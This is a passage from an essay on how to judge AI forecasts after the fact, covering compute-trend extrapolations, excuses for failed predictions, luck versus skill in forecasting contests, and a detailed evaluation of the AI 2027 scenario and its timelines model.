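Epoch AI measured 3.6-fold growth a year over the following years, which is a doubling about every six and a half months and close to the middle row. The reasoning was therefore sound, but the predicted date was several years too early, or far more than that if the longest doubling time is right. Companies may still reach the limit Carey described, perhaps around 2030.

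The faster rate also misled people about how much progress each unit of computation produced. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel pointed out that if computation had been growing faster than people thought, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Both were reasons to expect a slowdown. His reasoning was sound, and it applies equally in reverse. If computation was growing more slowly than OpenAI's figure implied, each unit had produced more progress, and the growth could continue for longer.

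### Who could have known

OpenAI's figure may have been a fair description of 2012 to 2018. According to the Montreal summary, either the longer period or the separate treatment of the largest systems is enough to explain the later study's slower rate. The mistake was to assume that the fast rate would continue. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) showed that the size of the largest training run had doubled less than once in the three years since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's.

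Carey was right that the trend could not last, but not for the reason he gave. He expected it to stop when a single run cost billions, but it stopped when the largest run, GPT-3's, cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million. He had allowed that it might end early for other reasons, so his forecast was correct, though partly by luck. Others drew a stronger forecast from the same numbers, which failed: that if AGI did not arrive by 2025, funding and interest would collapse in an "AI winter".

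How a judge marks the mistake should depend on when the forecaster used the figure. Carey used it two months after OpenAI published it, when it was the best available. One team in the 2022 tournament used it four years later. The team's written reasons, which Hadshar quotes, refer to Carey's calculation and conclude that a training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could afford. On that trend, a run in October 2022 should already have cost more than $10 billion, and the team could have noticed that nobody had come close to spending that much. *AI and Compute*, from the Georgetown think tank CSET, also extended the steep cost curve in 2022 and concluded that it would become unsustainable before the end of the decade.

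### Credit for being wrong for clear reasons

Commenters briefly discussed this argument under Carlsmith (2023), *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay about people who become more worried each time a new model appears. Carlsmith recalled that some people had seen the importance of scale early and had bet on it. One commenter replied that the public evidence from 2018 to 2021 had been consistent with AGI being a long way off, set out the affordability argument, and added that OpenAI had probably been wrong about the trend. Someone answered that this had been a good point at the time, but that the people who predicted AGI soon were right and deserved credit. The next comment agreed, and doubted that it made much sense to credit people for being "wrong for legible reasons", meaning reasons clear enough for others to check.

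The comment is right about accuracy, since a clear argument does not make a wrong forecast correct. A rule that rewarded clearly argued but wrong forecasts as much as correct ones would soon produce many wrong forecasts that were clearly argued. But if clarity counted for nothing, a judge would have to give the same mark to Carey in 2018, the team that repeated his figures in 2022, and someone who expected an AI winter because the subject bored him.

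Stating the reasons for a forecast also helps other people improve it. Because Carey published his formula and inputs, a reader can replace one number and get a better forecast, as in the table above, which would be impossible if the forecast had come from a hunch. The people who turned out to be right needed an answer to the affordability argument for their success to be more than luck. They could have answered that the growth rate was too high, or that returns to scale were better than they looked. Anyone who had never heard the argument was in the position of Harman's Jill, who missed the misleading denial on television.

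### Excuses

Nearly every failed forecaster can find a reason why the failure does not count. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the 2022 tournament, had earlier studied how experts on world politics react when events prove them wrong. His *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examined how far they fell back on what he calls belief-system defences. At least five of these defences have counterparts in AI. CXO Advisory's summary of his book *Expert Political Judgment* names three of them: the forecast was wrong only on timing, the predicted outcome almost happened, and the forecaster had bad luck. The other two are that the conditions of the forecast were never met, and that the error was "the right mistake" because the opposite one would have been worse.

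| Defence | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | Moravec's dates from the 1970s, which depended on government projects that never began | Fair, because he stated the conditions in advance |
| Wrong only on timing | Simon and Newell on a computer chess champion within ten years | An excuse, because the date was most of the forecast and it was almost thirty years out |
| Nearly right | Someone who said in 1990 that a computer would win a match against the champion by the end of 1996 | Fair, because Deep Blue won the rematch a year later |
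| The right mistake | Someone who predicted AGI by 2025 and says the warning was worth giving | A defence of giving the warning, which leaves the forecast as wrong as before |
| Bad luck | Ann, who gave Deep Blue's win a 10 per cent chance | Fair for one forecast, doubtful if it keeps happening |

Tetlock made the comparison with Bayesian updating, the rule for how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose Dana was 80 per cent confident in a theory that language models were about to stall, under which olympiad gold by 2025 had a 2.3 per cent chance. She put the other 20 per cent on a theory under which it had a 16 per cent chance. After the gold-level score, the first theory has a weight of 0.8 × 0.023 = 0.0184 and the second 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, so her confidence in the first should fall to 37 per cent. She can truthfully say that an unlikely event happened, but if she stays at 80 per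 cent, she is using bad luck as an excuse not to update.

People also apply these defences unevenly. Tetlock found that experts readily accept that they were almost right when a forecast fails, but reject the idea that they were almost wrong when one comes true. A judge can correct for this by asking in both cases for a particular event that nearly went the other way, such as the match Deep Blue lost in 1996. The defence of timing needs a limit too. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes Tetlock's account of experts who would say "Just wait" when their predictions had clearly failed. Waiting can be reasonable, but the forecaster should be able to name a new date and say what would count as failing again.

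The pattern of someone's misses is usually better evidence than any single explanation. Bad luck should cause misses in both directions, so a forecaster who has been too slow about AI four times in a row has a biased method, even if each miss has a plausible excuse. Carlsmith argues that people who can predict which way the next piece of evidence will move them should usually move now. He also argues that no one should think it more than 10 per cent likely that a probability they hold will later rise tenfold. Someone who gave olympiad gold a 2.3 per cent chance should therefore have thought it at most 10 per cent likely that they would ever raise that to 23 per cent. Cotra has also repeatedly underestimated AI, and acknowledged this in the title of a published piece.

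A failed forecast can be reasonable and still deserve criticism. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes Tetlock and Dan Gardner on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the American intelligence agencies' false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Jervis judged the conclusion both reasonable and wrong, but he did not excuse the agencies, because they had made correctable errors and been overconfident. The superforecasters' olympiad forecast deserves a similar judgment. It was reasonable in 2022 to think a gold-level score by 2025 unlikely, as Yudkowsky did, but their estimate of 2.3 per cent left almost no room for error, even though a participant had already written down how badly the last forecasts of mathematical progress had turned out.

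## Allowing for the number of people who guessed

Even a judge who examines one forecaster closely can go wrong by not knowing how many other people made forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people each pick a year at random between 2026 and 2065 for the arrival of AGI, and it arrives in 2041. About 25 of them will have picked the right year. Journalists will interview some of those 25 and ignore the other 975, so their readers will hear only from people who were exactly right.

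Even when a forecasting contest asks many questions, the winner may not be one of the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest in which 300 people gave probabilities for 100 events. The most accurate contestant knew the true probability of every event, and the least accurate was typically off by 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best few never won.

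The reason is easiest to see if every event has a true chance of 50 per cent. A perfect forecaster says 50 each time, and her Brier scores over 100 events add up to 25. People who say 40 or 60 at random average 26, but about 15 in every 100 of them will beat her because their errors happen to lean towards what occurred. The effect is weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. The simulation also assumes that errors are independent, while real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to make similar errors.

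Some people in forecasting tournaments have shown lasting skill. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's book on superforecasters on the blog Slate Star Codex, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status. But they had answered hundreds of questions on many subjects, whereas someone famous for predicting AI may have made only a few correct predictions on a single subject.

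### When a correct bold call is a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Fang's school, NYU Stern, explains in its summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to signals predict them often.

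Suppose that outcomes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The most accurate forecast is half the signal, because on average the other half is noise. Erin halves her signal, but Frank uses his whole signal as his forecast. Outcomes above 2 happen about once in 44 times, and each forecaster predicts one whenever their forecast is above 2.

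Suppose the outcome is 2.5. Frank calls it unless the noise is below −0.5, so he has a 69 per cent chance of being right. Erin calls it only if her signal is above 4, so she has a 7 per cent chance. Frank is therefore ten times as likely to call it, although his information is no better than Erin's and his average squared error over all his forecasts is twice hers.

Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. Denrell (2013) writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people in the experiments who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. In the newspaper's data, the analyst with the most correct extreme calls (six) had the worst record overall. His forecasts were off by 41.5 per cent, compared with an average of 17.4 per cent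 for the others.

Another of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, came closest to the actual figures in the last period of the data, when he correctly predicted high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. They found a correlation of 0.53 between how often forecasters called extreme outcomes and how large their errors were. A critic on the finance site Daily Speculations objects that the measure builds in this result, because people who stray far from the average will naturally have large errors. But an economist with better information would have strayed mainly when the average was about to be wrong, and would have had many extreme hits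 and small errors. The critic's other objection, that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, is stronger, since three years may contain only a few separate shocks to interest rates.

### Counting the false alarms

A judge can often tell bold forecasters from well-informed ones by checking what they said when nothing happened. Suppose 100 forecasters say each year whether a rare event, such as a financial crash, is coming. Twenty are bold and say yes half the time, whatever the evidence. The other 80 are careful, saying yes 10 per cent of the time when the event is coming and 1 per cent of the time when it is not.

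In a year when the event happens, 10 bold and 8 careful forecasters will have predicted it. So 56 per cent of the successful forecasters are bold, though bold forecasters make up only 20 per cent of the field. The table shows what happens if the judge then removes everyone who also predicted the event in a quiet year.

| Quiet years checked | Bold forecasters left | Careful forecasters left | Share who are bold |
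|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.9 | 39% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 9 | 0.02 | 7.3 | 0.3% |

Counting more hits has the opposite effect. If the event happens twice, on average about five bold forecasters and 0.8 careful ones will have predicted it both times, so 86 per cent of the people with two hits are bold. This fits Denrell's view that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke.

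People often judge forecasters only by dramatic events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. It also mentions the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, then acquitted on appeal.

They then show by simulation that this habit can make a bad forecaster look better than an ideal one. The ideal forecaster used all the information available in advance, and an extremist added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against the ideal forecaster's 1.35.

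Forecasters who know that the public will check their forecasts only after a disaster have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what was predicted rather than by what happened. *Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (2026) describes an imaginary agency that invests heavily in a flood model because it predicted the start of the last three large floods to within a day. If the agency looked at every flood the model had forecast, it might find 30.

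Anyone judging an AI forecaster should collect everything that person said would happen soon, including the advances that never came. Few forecasters publish such a list, though the State of AI Report includes its wrong predictions along with its right ones.

### When the surprising event keeps happening

Denrell and Fang's argument depends on extreme events being rare. But rapid progress in AI has happened repeatedly, including on the mathematics questions where the 2022 tournament's superforecasters thought it very unlikely.

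The ranking of the 100 forecasters can reverse depending on how often the event happens. If it happens in one year out of ten, a careful forecaster is right about nine times in ten and a bold one is right five times. If it happens in eight years out of ten, the careful forecaster is right fewer than three times in ten and the bold one is still right five times. The bold forecasters do better whenever the event happens more than about 55 per cent of the time.

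They still know nothing, since they say yes equally often whether or not the event is coming. They do better only because the careful group says no far too often. Someone who predicted rapid progress every year would do even better, getting eight out of ten right without knowing anything about any particular year. False alarms are now a weaker test, because people can raise them only in the two quiet years. So when a field has kept surprising people in the same direction, a record of correct bold calls is no longer a bad sign, but it is not strong evidence of insight either.

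### Ten questions about one trend

The evidence is weaker still if the correct predictions all have the same cause, like the thousand predictions about computer performance that would nearly all succeed or fail together. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits AI well. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 75 per cent chance of reaching each milestone, or slow, with a 25 per cent chance, and nobody knows which. The right forecast for every milestone is then 50 per cent. A bull who always says 75 per cent will beat that forecast if progress is fast, and a bear who always says 25 per cent will beat it if progress is slow, so one of them will nearly always look better than the person who judged the uncertainty correctly.

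Adding more milestones does not help. In the fast case, the bull's average Brier score is about 0.19 and the perfect forecaster's is 0.25, whether there are a hundred questions or a thousand. Averaged over both cases, the bull's score is 0.31, which is clearly worse, but the judge sees only one case.

AI test scores do tend to move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how models rank on different tests and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests of the same kind (0.79). If n results all have a correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as

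n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. For ten hits on AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73, this gives 1.3.

That figure is rough because the correlation describes how models rank, while the judge needs to know whether forecasters' surprises are correlated. Epoch AI also warns that including models released years apart raises the correlation, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any test. Forecasts for the next year cover a much narrower range of models.

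The dependence may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much a single general factor could explain of the variation in scores on four tests. The share fell from 92 per cent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 per cent for models released from September 2024, when companies began to train models specially for reasoning. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.43. By the formula, ten hits would then count as about 2.1 independent results, up from about 1.1. But the later period includes only four models, so one unusual model could account for much of the change.

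Questions about other effects of AI depend less on the same trend. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents to the AI Digest survey, who were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Someone who simply expected more of everything would have been right about revenue but wrong about public concern. A judge therefore learns more from one correct forecast on each of these subjects than from three on benchmarks.

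### Were the bulls merely bold?

People who expected rapid progress all along could object that they are unlike Frank or the person who made six extreme predictions. They had one general view, that models would keep improving as companies trained them with more computation, and it kept proving correct. They did not jump from one dramatic prediction to another because of a visit to a jeans factory. Scientists also get credit when one theory explains many results, even though those results are related.

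The objection is right that a steady view differs from a habit of overreacting. Denrell limits his argument to activities like trading shares, where results vary a great deal for reasons other than skill, and contrasts these with sprinting, where an unskilled outsider cannot win. Forecasting AI seems to fall between the two, because AI trends have been steadier than share prices but few people can show a long record of forecasting them.

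Still, a correct general view can also be lucky. Suppose someone who understands AI would predict a given result correctly 80 per cent of the time, and an enthusiast who does not understand it would do so 40 per cent of the time. One correct prediction then favours understanding by two to one. Ten independent correct predictions would favour it by about a thousand to one, but ten that depend entirely on one trend still favour it by only two to one.

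The bulls' best argument is that they were right over several years, not on several tests. Progress could have stalled in any of those years, as many people predicted. If four years counted as four independent results, the evidence would rise to 16 to one. In practice it would be somewhat weaker, because a trend that has lasted three years is likely to last a fourth.

A judge can check whether someone who was optimistic about AI had more than enthusiasm by looking at their other predictions. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood AI better, but experts may also tend to be optimistic about their own fields. Kurzweil was as optimistic about 2019 as he had been about 2009, but his predictions for 2019 were much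 less accurate.

An enthusiast will predict fast progress everywhere. Someone with a theory about computation should also be able to predict where progress will be slow and what would stop it, and each of those predictions can be wrong independently of the others. In the 2025 survey, the most convincing optimist would have expected revenue to grow almost fivefold and the public to care less about AI than most respondents predicted.

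## Judging a forecast before its date arrives: AI 2027

A judge can take most of these steps before a forecast's date arrives, when hindsight cannot yet mislead her. The best-known open forecast about AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), whose website drew almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. It tells a month-by-month story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that builds AI that is good at AI research and uses it to build better AI. In the story, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers in March 2027, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

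### What the forecast claims

The whole AI 2027 story is unlikely to come true. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's five authors, describes a trade-off between giving specific details and being likely to be right. A story with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has an 11 per cent chance of being right throughout. So a judge has to choose which claims to test, and the most important is the date.

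The date was less definite than the title suggests. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still put most of the probability on the years after it.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion paper, gave probabilities for when the first milestone, the superhuman coder, would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, about 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. After allowing for everything they could think of, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch worked on the same model and arrived at 2033. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, they added about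 a year to the model's date because governments might intervene, or companies might have setbacks or not make superhuman coders their priority.

If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the story will have been right about the date, but Lifland's median will have been about three years too late. People will be tempted to credit every author, so the judge should record now who gave which date.

### The timelines model

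The first of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, but for tasks that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time, not half. They started from 15 minutes in March 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Then they guessed the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose ten years, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length.

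The date also depends on the shape of the curve. If every doubling takes the same time T, then n doublings take nT. In the faster-than-exponential version, which Lifland and Jurkovic call superexponential, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the total is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The table applies both formulas to the two targets. It leaves out a few months' adjustment for cost and speed, and the help that AI gives to AI research.

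| Target | Doublings needed | Date if doubling time is constant | Date if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 months | 10 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| Lifland: 10 years | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The assumed shape of the curve moves Lifland's date by three years, so it may well be the deciding assumption of this method. He gave superexponential growth a 45 per cent chance, plain exponential growth 45 per cent, and slowing growth 10 per cent. His reasons for considering superexponential growth were that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019, and that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

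Lifland gave more weight to the second method. It first estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that also appeared in the 2025 survey. It then adds time for each gap between RE-Bench and a real job, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's middle estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The model shortens this time by assuming that AI will increasingly speed up research, with algorithms improving 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder.

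### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through the model's code. He found that removing the assumed speed-up from AI research moved Lifland's median under the second method about four years later.

His best-known objection concerns the superexponential curve. The total in the formula above can't exceed 10T, or 45 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by December 2028 wherever it starts. If AI in March 2025 could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds, reaching Lifland's target would take 52 doublings instead of 16, but under the formula, the superhuman coder would arrive only eight months later. A Reddit user who tried this starting value in the full simulation found that the most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

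Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the reasons for expecting it are stronger for long tasks. That answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the curve also behaves oddly for very long tasks. It takes AI from tasks of a thousand work-years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks, and titotal asked what could change in that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that a jump from 100 years to 1,000 would probably be much easier than one from a day to ten days. Nobody has measurements of such tasks, so this part of the curve is based on intuition.

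The data also did not determine the shape of the curve, which is Goodman's problem of the green and grue emeralds. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible argument behind it, and got dates for the superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never. METR's plain exponential gave 2031 for Jurkovic's target and 2035 for Lifland's.

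Another objection pointed towards a real mistake. Titotal took the model's formula for how much AI speeds up research and ran it backwards from 2025. The formula implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in this formula. The code increased the whole pace of research, including the human contribution, when they had meant to increase only the extra speed from AI. In their example, research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and ends at 8.5 times. Halfway there, the intended speed is 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87, but the code gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. The intended formula also passes titotal's backwards test, because the extra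 speed shrinks towards zero in earlier years and leaves the human pace unchanged.

Titotal's objections to the RE-Bench step had mixed success. Lifland and Jurkovic had published a curve fitted to past scores, but their simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the paper should have made this clear. Titotal also showed that the curve depended on the highest score Lifland and Jurkovic thought possible, and that a fit without that assumption gave a limit of about 0.5, which AI had almost reached already. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this limit made no sense when known solutions scored 1.0. They were right that the limit was too low, since an AI system scored 1.13 by the end of 2025.

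Finally, titotal noticed that a graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model. Lifland checked it against runs of the simulation and agreed that it did not represent them.

### A flawed model or none

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, that companies now release models sooner after training them, because he showed that this was, if anything, evidence against it. But they kept their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In their revised models, the chance was about 25 to 40 per cent, and more than 10 per cent without superexponential growth.

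They also argued that theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults. A commenter replied that being the best of its kind was a poor defence. The technical details looked to him like free parameters that the authors had tuned to match their intuitions. Lifland admitted that he had probably done this unintentionally to some extent, but said the modelling had also changed their minds, and that Kokotajlo had moved his date to 2028 largely because of it.

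Another commenter thought that nobody could get such a forecast from a simple extrapolation, and saw the model as a check that the authors' wider view of AI did not contradict known trends. Lifland gave this some support in an interview with AXRP, recalling that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. If the commenter is right, mistakes in the model do less damage to the forecast. But the model also deserves less of the credit if the forecast comes true, and a judge would have to examine the reasons Kokotajlo already had.

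Another criticism, in *comments on ai 2027*, is that people have a poor record with forecasts that start from a benchmark and add up the remaining gaps. They are bad at guessing which skills a job needs, so they find new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply there accepts chess as a warning, since people once thought that only a general intelligence could play it well, which is why Hofstadter's forecast failed.

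Titotal most disliked people basing life decisions on the model, and he recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. A writer on AI governance replied that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on an unstated model in which AI changes little. Policies that suit a five-year wait for advanced AI may also differ greatly from those that suit a thirty-year wait, and there may be no safe compromise between them.

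The governance writer seems right about decisions. Most of titotal's own six curves, none of which he endorsed, put superhuman coders within ten years, which is reason enough to prepare. But the best available model for guiding action can still be too weak to support a particular year, so a forecaster who names the right year needs more than that model to show that it was not luck.

### How the authors graded themselves

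The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the story with events. The team divided actual progress on each measure by predicted progress, so a score of 1 means that events kept pace with the story. The overall score was about 0.65. The story covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At the slower pace, its events would take about 51 months and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. When the team allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the date moved to mid-2030.

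Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against typical runs of the forecasting model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, but 0.66 times when measured against the graph that titotal criticised. Kokotajlo had used that graph in 2025 to argue that a new AI model fitted the forecast. The strict rule of using the prediction as its authors presented it at the time therefore favours the lower score.

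The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. The team averaged them by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. This was a reasonable choice, even though a simple average would have given the team a more favourable 75 per cent.

The next grading came in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the method, and used 75 per cent as a working figure. Some of the rise since February may be because the team had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench result. The update also records some misses. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened, and a survey had found no growth in public concern about AI.

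### How the dates moved

In May 2025, five weeks after publication, Lifland revised both methods. The first method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030. The main cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

The team's later forecasts are hard to compare because the milestone changed. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human programmers to do so, which is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for all of AI research and is harder to achieve.

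| When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030, Jurkovic 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for the whole team |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which adds that Lifland's date had moved earlier by a similar amount. The November figure, the newest, was prompted by a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the report found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast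 being plausible, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That put reality five months ahead of the story. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They assume in both forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development.

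This is a reversal from August, when the speed-up of research had lagged further behind the story than most other measures. The change probably reflects both very rapid growth in AI's contribution over three months and poor earlier estimates. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. That should reduce confidence in the model, and the team has begun to look for what went wrong.

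Many other people moved their dates earlier after METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives examples, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because they were responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### What would make a hit deserved

*AI 2027* describes a mechanism as well as a date. In its scenario, AI learns to code, then to do research, and the research produces better AI at an increasing speed. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, anyone judging the forecast will need to know whether it came about this way.

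METR's estimate suggests that it might, but some people dispute the cause of the recent speed-up. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that a likely cause is experimental compute, the computing power companies use to try out ideas. If Anthropic ran many more experiments, progress could double without AI doing much of the research. Davidson (2026) suggests in *Updates from METR report* that some of the gain came because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He still thinks the report strongly supports earlier automation of AI research.

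A judge could test the two explanations by looking at a company that expanded its computing power but made little use of AI researchers. That company should have sped up too if experimental compute is the cause, but fallen behind if AI is the cause.

Time horizons already look shorter than the story's. A typical run of the 2025 forecasting model that matches the story's dates has an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's latest figure for the best public models is 27 hours at 50 per cent success. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed 80 per cent horizons are about a fifth as long, which would put the comparable figure at a little over five hours. METR's new tasks are harder, and companies may have better models they have not released, so the true gap is probably smaller. But Naam found that the story's horizons were more than 100 times as long as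 those OpenAI and Google report for real work inside their companies.

The table shows how a judge might grade a superhuman coder that arrives in 2027.

| How it arrives | Mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the research, and progress keeps accelerating | Hit | Mostly earned |
| Companies' extra computing power does most of the work, and AI helps little | Miss | Lucky, as Hsu was about Go |
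| AI speeds up research, but time horizons stay far below the model's curve | Hit for the story, miss for the first method | Credit for the story's causal account, little for the extrapolation |

Even in the first case, the exact year would be partly luck. Changes to the modelling moved the 2025 model's median by 15 to 18 months in five weeks, without any major news about AI. The code also contained a bug that made the date nine months too early, and the later model greatly underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. If 2027 turns out to be right, these errors will have partly cancelled, as Clara's did. The broader claim, that automated AI research was a serious possibility within a few years, would best survive such corrections.

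The last part of AI 2027 needs its own test, because a superhuman coder in 2027 would not show that superintelligence follows within months. Tadepalli points out that METR's report is about automating AI research and provides no evidence on whether AI would then surpass experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could slow the feedback loop later. If coding is automated in 2027 and superintelligence takes another ten years, Kokotajlo and colleagues will have been right about when coding would be automated but wrong about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

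A deliberate slowdown would make the forecast harder to judge. Lifland and Jurkovic's model assumed no slowdown by governments or companies, so a pause in 2027 would be a fair reason not to count a miss against it. Since August the team has applied the same condition to all its forecasts. The excuse would hold only if the pause delayed the work, which a judge could check by comparing the pace of research before and after the pause began.

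## Deciding what credit the forecaster deserves

If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, people will argue about how much credit Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve for predicting it. Philosophers have long argued about the narrower question of what a person must contribute to a success before it counts as theirs, because some of them think that knowing something means deserving credit for being right about it.

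### Success through skill

Ernest Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hit the target because of the archer's skill. A review of his book *Epistemic Explanations* describes a skilfully shot arrow that hits the target only because a second gust of wind corrects for a first that blew it off course. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, a belief is knowledge only when it is apt.

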